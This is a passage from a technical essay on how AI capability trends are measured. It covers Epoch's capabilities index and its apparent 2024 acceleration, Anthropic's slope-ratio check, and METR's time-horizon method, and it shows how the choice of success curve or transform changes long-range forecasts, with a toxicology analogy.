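Two scales can also have a correlation of 0.97 and still space AI models very differently. For example, ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, but on the squared scale the top quarter of models spans a range seven times as wide as the bottom quarter does.

### The bend in 2024

When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend one break, the best fit put it in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, about 1.95 times as fast. They required a factor of 2 to count a change as an acceleration, so this one narrowly missed. Starting from the same point, a line with the later slope would after three years be 0.42 units above one with the overall slope of 0.55 units a year, a lead of about nine months.

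The method also gives many false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when there was one as when there wasn't. A report should then raise someone's confidence in a real acceleration from 50% to about 72%. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single sharp break.

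Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a stronger test by comparing how well eight trend shapes predict later results. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are adjustable numbers.

| Trend shape | Ability at time t |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break |
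| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch tried the shapes on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, a period they chose in advance, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values between releases so that frequent releases didn't look like faster progress.

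Splitting reasoning models from other AI models gave the best predictions for the index, the time horizons and the maths benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other AI models. Several other accelerating trends also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML. That benchmark allows an AI model only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not reward the skills that developers have recently trained. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

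This is good evidence against a single straight line on the index, because every shape had to predict results it wasn't fitted to. But Epoch's researchers already knew about reasoning models when they decided to test a split there. Apart from the reasoning split and the piecewise line, every shape is either straight or accelerating, so the test couldn't find a smooth slowdown. The test also takes the scale as given, and a different success curve might have favoured a different shape.

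### Faster progress or sharper benchmarks

After Epoch's comparison, Lewis suggested that a change in the benchmarks may explain the bend. Many new benchmarks have come out since the start of 2024, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. If these benchmarks gave reasoning more weight in the index, reasoning models would score above the old trend even if AI models were not improving any faster overall.

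Lewis found that the newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, which pulls discriminations down, the ratio rises to about 2. Lewis would expect higher discrimination in newer benchmarks if the index had tilted, because benchmarks that test what reasoning models do well would separate those models sharply from others.

Because the equation corrects for discrimination, sharper benchmarks would create a bend only if that correction were wrong. To make a steady rise of 0.352 units a year look like 0.689, the fit would have to underestimate the discrimination of newer benchmarks by a factor of nearly 2. Removing the penalty raises their relative discrimination from 1.5 to 2, a factor of only 1.33. That would reduce the later slope to about 0.52, still almost 1.5 times the earlier one. This estimate is rough because the figures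 come from different versions of the index. It suggests that the penalty accounts for at most part of the bend, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from the change in the skills that the benchmarks test.

Lewis also compares the bend across Epoch's measures. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no bend. In the maths index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the others, and the bend looks smaller than in the main index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024 as consistent with the bend in the index. Lewis replies that METR's tasks also change partway along the scale, from very short actions to longer projects, so the two measures may share a distortion.

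Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, because Epoch's explanation for WeirdML predicts the same result and four measures are too few to decide between the two explanations. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and maths, where AI models are easier to train because computers can check their answers automatically. Epoch warns that other skills may not have sped up as much, which is close to part of Lewis's argument.

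Epoch and Lewis still disagree about programming and maths. Epoch thinks AI models really started improving faster, while Lewis thinks some of the change may come from the benchmarks. A fixed set of tasks that could distinguish stronger from weaker AI models both before and after 2024 would help settle this, because its mix of skills couldn't change halfway through. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range.

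### What Epoch means by "linear"

Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, meaning that in theory "a 10 point jump should be equally 'impressive'" whether it starts at 100 or at 140. It adds that the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. Linear here means only that the scale's steps are equal, so progress measured on it could still accelerate.

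The equation supports only the narrower claim that equal steps add equal log-odds on a given benchmark. People may not find such steps equally impressive. With the earlier data included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, yet Ho and colleagues report that many people seemed less impressed by the second. Their two suggested explanations are that there were many more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for older AI models are unreliable. Both are plausible, but if people's impressions depend on how often companies release AI models, those impressions are a poor test of whether the steps are equal.

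Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A high score doesn't mean an AI model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

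### Anthropic's ratio of slopes

Anthropic uses changes in slope to look for the kind of acceleration that would cross its safety threshold. Its own version of the index covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic described the method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report that accompanied the release:

1. Estimate the ability of every AI model, and keep the best configuration of each Anthropic model.
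2. Remove any that did not set a new high for Anthropic.
3. Choose an earlier release as the breakpoint and fit one line before it and one after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

Anthropic did this with three different breakpoints. A summary page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes in points a year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
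| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, so almost all of the variation comes from the later slope, which depends on very few models. When the break is at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

With so few data points, a one-off jump looks the same as a lasting acceleration. A comment on the post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes figures that Anthropic gave with its next release, Opus 4.7. The earlier trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Suppose the 5.8 points were a single jump and the underlying rate never changed. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would then be 3.6 if the later segment covers two months and 1.4 if it covers a year. The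 same jump could therefore put the ratio above or below a threshold of 2, depending on the breakpoint.

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported scores of 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the whole trend upwards once, without making it permanently steeper. There is still a lot of uncertainty, because the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a range equivalent to more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

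Anthropic checked the original result by removing groups of benchmarks and AI models, and by recalculating the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The recalculation was meant to show whether every new AI model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, most of which were too easy for Mythos Preview. It also interviewed the people involved about what caused the bend, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI.

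None of these checks tests whether the steps on the scale are equal. The ratio is unaffected by an affine change, which multiplies both slopes by the same constant. A curved transform h multiplies each slope by its own steepness, h′, at that point on the scale:

new ratio ≈ old ratio × h′(later abilities)/h′(earlier abilities)

If h is twice as steep at the later abilities as at the earlier ones, a steady trend gets a ratio of 2. METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, are an extreme example. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points on the index, and the index rises by 13 or 14 points a year, a developer that measured progress in minutes would report that its rate of progress doubled every four to five months, even though the index rose in a straight line.

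Equal steps are hardest to establish at the top of the scale, where Anthropic has the fewest benchmarks and measures the later slope.

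## Whether METR's time horizons depend on the assumed success curve

METR avoids part of this problem because it measures how hard each task is instead of estimating it from AI results. It times skilled people on the task and uses the logarithm of their time as the difficulty. An AI model's position on the scale can therefore be stated in minutes of human work, and it doesn't shift when METR tests another model. But METR still uses a logistic success curve to turn results into horizons, and critics suspect that this curve produces the straight line.

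### How the method works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are the eight-hour research projects in RE-Bench. The procedure has five steps:

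1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
2. Have each AI model attempt every task about eight times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each AI model separately, find the h and β that best fit its results in the equation below.
4. Read off h, which is the 50% time horizon.
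5. Fit a straight line to log h against release date.

The equation in step 3 is

success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the logistic curve, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2. The number β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

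Step 5 fits the line

log₂ h = a + bd

where d is the date in years. Raising 2 to the power of each side gives

h = 2^a × 2^(bd)

So the straight line and exponential growth describe the same trend, with the horizon doubling every 1/b years. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

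Step 5 doesn't use the logistic curve, and a horizon can be defined without it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon as the human time at which an AI model's average success rate on tasks of that length falls to 50%. If METR had hundreds of tasks at every length, it could find that point directly, and any sensible curve would give nearly the same answer. This differs from Epoch's index, where the assumed curve itself sets the spacing of abilities.

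METR has few tasks of some lengths, so the curve has to fill the gaps. The original set had few tasks between 15 seconds and four minutes. The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best AI models improved that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, of which shash42 counted only six, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

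### Whether the logistic curve builds in the line

In the same post, shash42 makes the stronger claim that the straight line follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. To support this, shash42 recalculated the horizons using only each AI model's overall accuracy on HCAST, the spread of task lengths and a fixed β of 0.7. The trend was still a straight line, even though the calculation did not include which tasks each model had solved.

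The algebra explains why accuracy was enough. With β fixed, the best-fitting h is the one for which

sum of predicted success probabilities = number of successes

Two AI models with the same number of successes therefore get the same horizon, even if one solved the short tasks and the other the long ones. METR's own fit also estimates β, so it partly depends on which tasks an AI model solved. But Lewis notes that when every AI model attempts every task, the total score still almost determines the estimated ability.

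A simpler curve shows how scores turn into horizons. Suppose an AI model succeeds at every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one, and that task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from t₁ to t₂. Its score s is then the share of that scale lying below h, so

log₂ h = log₂ t₁ + s × log₂(t₂/t₁)

Steady gains in score therefore give steady gains in log horizon, even without a logistic curve. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, so the score should rise by about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles. Lewis found about the same figure in METR's results. The logistic curve gives nearly the same answer as the sharp cutoff because it is symmetric, so the failures it predicts below the horizon roughly balance the successes it predicts above it, except near the ends of the range.

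A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied in the comments on shash42's post that the trend was still exponential after replacing the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit of success against log time. The researcher's explanation was that task lengths are spread roughly logarithmically, raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and AI models consistently do worse on longer tasks. Another commenter had estimated each AI model's success rate at a given length mainly from tasks of similar length. These estimates were more uncertain because they draw less on tasks of other lengths, but the overall trend was similar.

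So shash42 was right that accuracy contains nearly all the information in a horizon, but wrong that the logistic curve produces the straight-line trend. The curve converts an extra solved task into a longer horizon, but doesn't affect how many months pass before an AI model solves that task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in fitting the horizons. If the best score had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too.

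### Whether the choice of tasks builds it in

The critic can blame the tasks instead of the curve, since METR chose how their lengths were distributed. The table shows how scores would change under two different distributions of task length if the horizon doubled every year. It again assumes a sharp cutoff at the horizon.

| Horizon | Score, lengths evenly spread in log time (1 second to 30 hours) | Score, lengths evenly spread in minutes (0 to 30 hours) |
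|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 59% | 0.8% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 3.3% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 6.7% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 13.3% |

The scores rise in a straight line in the middle column and double each year in the last one, but the horizons are the same. METR's choice of tasks therefore helps explain why raw scores rose steadily. It doesn't explain why horizons grew exponentially, as long as there are enough tasks of every length to locate the 50% point. Kwa and colleagues checked this by reweighting their tasks to match other distributions of length. Their results stayed largely the same under this and several other changes.

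The change from one type of task to another could still distort the trend. Lewis found that the relation between score and log horizon bends slightly at a score of about 25%, where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin, and that the score starts rising faster with time at about the same point. Lewis suspects that HCAST tasks separate strong from weak AI models more sharply, because completing a long task requires getting many small steps right. Steady progress would then look faster once AI models reached the HCAST tasks, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

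The claim that longer tasks are harder for AI models is empirical and could have been false. A commenter on shash42's post gives the example of a calculator, which multiplies long numbers as reliably as short ones until the result no longer fits on the display. The time a person needs for the same multiplication is a poor predictor of whether the calculator will succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found a similarly weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

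The relation is much stronger for METR's software tasks. Averaged over AI models, success falls by about 7 percentage points for each doubling of human time, with an R-squared of 0.83. Another commenter removed the single-step tasks and found that the slope barely changed, but R-squared fell to 0.51. A narrower range of lengths would lower R-squared even if the relation stayed the same. A further comment gives the example that if every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the differences in success.

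Lewis accepts that the exponential relation between score and horizon is a finding and not a definition, but suspects it comes from how human completion times grow with difficulty. That would change how to interpret the line, but not the forecast in minutes.

### Eleven other curves

The logistic curve matters more for the newest AI models, because METR has few tasks long enough to defeat them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's Alexander Barry compared METR's curve with eleven alternatives:

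| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Logistic with a fixed slope | Uses the same β for every AI model |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Caps success at 99.5%, even on trivial tasks |
| Beta-binomial with a ceiling | Also allows repeated attempts at a task to succeed or fail together |
| Cauchy | Approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Treats failure like a death in a survival study |
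| Logistic and Cauchy by least squares (two fits) | Give less weight to surprising results where the curve is near 0% or 100% |
| Local regression, monotone spline, isotonic fit and rolling average (four fits) | Follow the data without a fixed formula for the whole curve |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any AI model at the time. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. Most alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The horizons of other AI models usually varied less.

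The main cause is that AI models occasionally fail very short tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on the very short ones, so each of these failures counts heavily against a steep curve. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

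The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 depended partly on its results on tasks that took people seconds or minutes. This is a clear fault in the fitted curve, because better results should not lower a measure of ability. In early March 2026, METR had fixed a related mistake, a penalty on β that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The choice of success curve affects estimates of recent progress much more than the long-run trend. About 14 doublings separate GPT-2's horizon of two seconds from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.5 removes only 0.6 of a doubling, or about four months at the original doubling time of 207 days. But Opus 4.6 was only 2.4 doublings ahead of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If a different curve lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 35%, the largest reduction Barry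 found for recent AI models, and left GPT-5's unchanged, the gap would shrink by about a quarter, to 1.8 doublings.

For long forecasts, errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues calculated that at the past rate of growth, AI models would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1. Halving every horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

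### What predicted the hidden tasks best

Barry also tested how well the curves predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes. For each AI model and task family, Barry hid the model's results on that family, fitted the curve to its other results, and predicted the hidden ones. Hiding whole families is a stricter test than hiding single tasks, because a model's success on a small crossword is good evidence of how it will do on a slightly larger one.

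The logistic curve with one fixed slope did best on both of Barry's measures, squared error and log-likelihood. METR's curve, the Weibull curve and local regression also did well. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model evidently added more noise than useful information.

The shared slope also gives the log horizon a clearer meaning. The odds of success in METR's equation are (h/t)^β, so if β is the same for every AI model, doubling h multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β. This is the equal-step property of the Rasch form. If slopes differ, one AI model can be better than another on short tasks and worse on long ones, so a difference in log horizon has no fixed effect on the odds. A shared slope also makes the 80% trend exactly parallel to the 50% trend. When METR estimated each model's slope separately in 2025, the two trends had doubling times of 204 and 207 days, which suggests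 that the slopes hadn't drifted much over time.

Barry considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on RE-Bench. METR (2026) says that its error bars have typically spanned a factor of about 2 in each direction, and more for recent AI models. However, much of this error is shared across AI models. If METR picks unusually hard tasks of a given length, every model's horizon comes out too short, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope much. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models, the new estimates generally fell within the earlier intervals.

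Errors in the task lengths may explain some of the disagreement between curves. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks that seem longest are often ones whose length someone overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest AI models. Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes on METR's curve, 7 hours 51 minutes with the fixed slope and 6 hours 49 minutes on the Weibull curve. These horizons are much closer together than the uncorrected ones, but they depend on the extrapolation, and adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

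### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All of METR's logistic fits assume that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their simpler statistical model is

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth, rising spline, a curve made of joined polynomial pieces. If f is a straight line, the equation becomes METR's logistic curve with a shared slope. Barry's splines had not outperformed that curve, probably because Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used a single f for all 26 models, so every result helped to estimate its shape.

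Their fuller statistical model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and tasks in the same family be easy or hard together. METR's data support this change. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, whereas the logistic curve with independent attempts predicts about 60%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an AI model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

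Nguyen and Fithian cross-validated their statistical models by hiding about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time. They scored the predictions with log-likelihood, with the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), and with two scores that depend only on the estimated horizons. They computed each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, for 12 scores in all.

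The score for the 50% horizon gives a penalty of half a point for each failure on a task shorter than the AI model's horizon and for each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. If an AI model succeeds on a task with probability p, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p) when the horizon is above that task and 0.2p when it is below. The first is smaller only if p exceeds 0.8, so the best place for the horizon is where the success rate falls to 80%.

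Both of their statistical models had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 scores, and that curve had beaten METR's version with separate slopes on 11. This is consistent evidence that f is bent, but the 12 scores are not independent because they reuse the same tasks and attempts. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the data were too noisy to show a clear advantage.

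The bend is a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit between 3 and 30 minutes and by 3 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If ability rises by 1 unit a year, the horizon takes one year to cross the first range and three years to cross the second. The log horizon would rise quickly and then slow down, even though ability rose steadily. So if f is bent, ability and log horizon can't both follow a straight line over that range. With noisy data, though, both could look nearly straight.

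### Why METR's horizons look like ability

Nguyen and Fithian then shifted and rescaled the abilities from their fuller statistical model to fit METR's published log horizons as closely as possible, and got an R-squared of 0.996. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did.

This happens because estimating ability uses results from the whole task set, while converting it into minutes depends on one point on the curve. METR treats difficulty as log time, and Nguyen and Fithian treat it as f(log time). The two differ mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, so both methods estimate a similar ability for an AI model because of its results on the other tasks. METR then takes that ability as the log horizon. Nguyen and Fithian instead find the human time whose difficulty matches the ability, and in the flat stretch a small change in difficulty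 means a large change in time.

The match isn't mathematically guaranteed, and it would have been worse if f had been further from a straight line. Even an R-squared this high can't prove that the two scales have the same spacing. But the comparison suggests that, for AI models with horizons in the flat stretch, METR's chart shows ability on METR's tasks more accurately than it shows the length of task they complete half the time. A straight line on the chart is then mainly evidence that this ability, measured in log-odds, is growing steadily, and the minutes on the axis are approximate labels.

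### What held-out tasks can and cannot test

Held-out tasks can show which curve best predicts success on tasks like the ones METR already has. Results on these tasks supported a shared slope in Barry's test and a bend in Nguyen and Fithian's. Either test could have gone the other way, and a curve that only fit noise would have predicted the held-out task families badly.

This evidence doesn't extend beyond METR's task set, which has no tasks over 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f should stay nearly straight for longer tasks. If f became flat again beyond 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it became steeper, their growth could slow while ability kept rising. Correct predictions on hidden eight-hour tasks give no direct evidence about which will happen.

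The hidden tasks also come from the same kind of work as the rest. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources or mistakes that can't be undone. No task scored above 8, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower per feature than task length alone would predict, but the models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. The similar rates are some reassurance about the trend, though the tasks leave out the messiest work.

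Held-out tasks also cannot show whether log time is the right scale for a straight line. As with Lord's rescaled abilities, one could label the tasks in minutes instead of log minutes and adjust f to match without changing any prediction.

Finally, these tests don't check predictions about AI models that haven't been run yet. When Barry or Nguyen and Fithian hide a family of tasks, they estimate the AI model's ability from its results on other families, without using release dates. Two forecasters could therefore use Nguyen and Fithian's curve and get identical scores on every hidden task, even if one expects horizons to keep doubling and the other expects them to stop growing next month. Jonas Moss found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that four trend shapes fit METR's data equally well but gave different forecasts. Only results from later AI models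 can show which forecast is right.

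## Whether rival transforms and trend shapes give the same forecast

When past results don't settle which transform or trend shape to use, a forecaster can repeat the forecast with another one and see how far the predicted date moves, without waiting for later results. Rival forecasts often agree closely on next year's scores but differ by years on when a high threshold will be reached, so comparing only next year's scores can hide the disagreement.

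### One benchmark on four scales

Suppose the best pass rate on a benchmark is 10% in year 0 and 50% in year 1. Because there are only two points, a straight line fits them exactly on any of the four common scales. The table gives the year each line reaches a given pass rate.

| Target | Complementary log-log | Probit | Logit | Gompertz | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.25 | under 6 weeks |
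| 80% | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 6 months |
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 11 months |
| 99% | 2.01 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 4.53 | 2.5 years |
| 99.9% | 2.22 | 3.41 | 4.14 | 6.45 | 4.2 years |

On each scale, the number of years left to reach 99% is the remaining distance divided by the distance covered in the first year. On the complementary log-log scale, the rise from 10% to 50% covers 1.88 units and the rise from 50% to 99% covers 1.89, so the second rise takes about one more year. On the Gompertz scale, the same two rises cover 1.20 and 4.23 units, so the second takes three and a half years.

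A result from halfway through the first year could in principle show which scale is right. At year 0.5 the lines give pass rates of 23.7% (complementary log-log), 25.0% (logit), 26.1% (probit) and 28.3% (Gompertz). But a pass rate p measured on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A benchmark would need 700 to 760 tasks, depending on which line is right, for the gap between the logit and Gompertz lines to equal two standard errors. FrontierMath has only 300 problems, and the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian used had only 228 tasks.

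Even 760 tasks would be enough only if the 10% and 50% pass rates were exact. If all three pass rates came from separate samples of equal size, each sample would need about 1,200 tasks.

Results near the target are much more useful for showing which transform is right. At year 2 the Gompertz line is at 81%, the logit line at 90% and the complementary log-log line at 99%. It would then take fewer than 80 tasks to tell the logit from the Gompertz, about a tenth as many as at year 0.5. So when four transforms agree on a score between two known scores, the forecaster learns very little, because the transforms would nearly agree there whichever one was right. The forecaster would learn much more if they agreed on the date for 99%, but in this example they don't.

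### How much data it takes to tell two curves apart

The logit and the probit are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both scales treat success and failure symmetrically and both lines pass through 50% at year 1, so both give exactly 90% at year 2, where no number of tasks could separate them. Separating them would take about 6,500 tasks at year 0.5 and between 400 and 1,000 at year 3, when the logit line gives 98.8% and the probit line 99.5%.

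The logit is close to a fixed multiple of the probit over the middle range of pass rates. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function* gives the multiple as about 1.6 near a pass rate of 50%, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%, but it rises to 1.98 at 99% and 2.24 at 99.9%.

Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination between Alternative Binary Response Models*, considered an experiment with three dose levels. They calculated the power of a significance test to reject the logistic curve when the normal curve is true, and the reverse, and used the result to find a good spacing for the doses. They concluded that the test needs about 1,000 observations for even modest sensitivity.

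Later methods have not made it much easier to tell logit and probit curves apart. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, summarises a 2010 comparison by Chen and Tsurumi of five criteria for doing so, including Akaike's. When about half the observations were successes, none of the five was much good at picking the right curve. When successes and failures were unbalanced, two of them worked with samples of at least 1,000. Benchmark designers usually aim for tasks that current AI models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Such tasks help rank the models, but their mix of passes and failures makes the curve harder to identify.

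Repeating the same tasks adds limited information because an AI model's attempts at one METR task usually all succeed or all fail. Eight attempts at each of 228 tasks are therefore worth far fewer than 1,824 independent observations.

Two curves can agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give a forecaster different dates. Statisticians often say that the choice of curve hardly matters, and for their purposes they are usually right. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, fits four curves to the same data and gets very similar predictions from all of them. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) proves that the logit and the probit are "perfectly predictively concordant", meaning that they give the same answer once each probability is rounded to a yes or a no. All four lines in the example cross 50% at year 1, so they would be perfectly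 concordant too, but the dates when they reach 99% span two and a half years.

The same paper quotes a complaint by the probability theorist William Feller about researchers who spent decades trying to establish a law of logistic growth. They fitted the logistic curve to human populations, bacterial colonies and the development of railways, and found that both the height and the weight of plants and animals followed it. Feller pointed out that height and weight cannot both follow the same distribution, and that the normal, the Cauchy and other curves fitted the same data as well or better. The good fits all came from the range where the curves coincide, but logistic extrapolations of population were "demonstrably unreliable".

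### Low doses in toxicology

Toxicologists have had to make decisions despite this problem for decades. They test chemicals on animals at high doses because the risks that concern regulators are too small to observe. An experiment would need about three million animals to have a 95% chance of producing even one case of a cancer with a one-in-a-million risk. So toxicologists fit a curve to the results at high doses and extend it to lower ones.

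The benchmark example also applies to chemical doses, with the logarithm of the dose in place of the date. Suppose no animals develop tumours without the chemical, 10% do at a dose of 1, and 50% do at a dose of 10. The table shows by what factor the dose must be cut from 1 to reach a lower risk.

| Curve, fitted to the logarithm of dose | Risk of 1% | Risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (probit) | 7 times | 510 times |
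| Logistic (logit) | 12 times | 190,000 times |
| Complementary log-log | 18 times | 1,400,000 times |

Three dose-response curves pass exactly through the same two observations. The highest and lowest doses they give for a risk of 1% differ by a factor of less than 3, but for a risk of one in a million the factor is about 2,700.

Real data behave in much the same way. In its cancer guidelines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1986) warned that different curves may fit the observations reasonably well but still differ greatly at low doses, and that goodness of fit is not an effective way to choose among them. The agency's 2005 guidelines cite Krewski and Van Ryzin (1981) and a later study for the finding that the common curves give similar doses for responses as low as 1%. They also say that experiments with about 50 animals per group generally support curve fitting down to an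 increase in response of between 1% and 10%. So the curves agree roughly as far down as the data go. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a review for the UK's Food Standards Agency, says that risk estimates below that range differ immensely.

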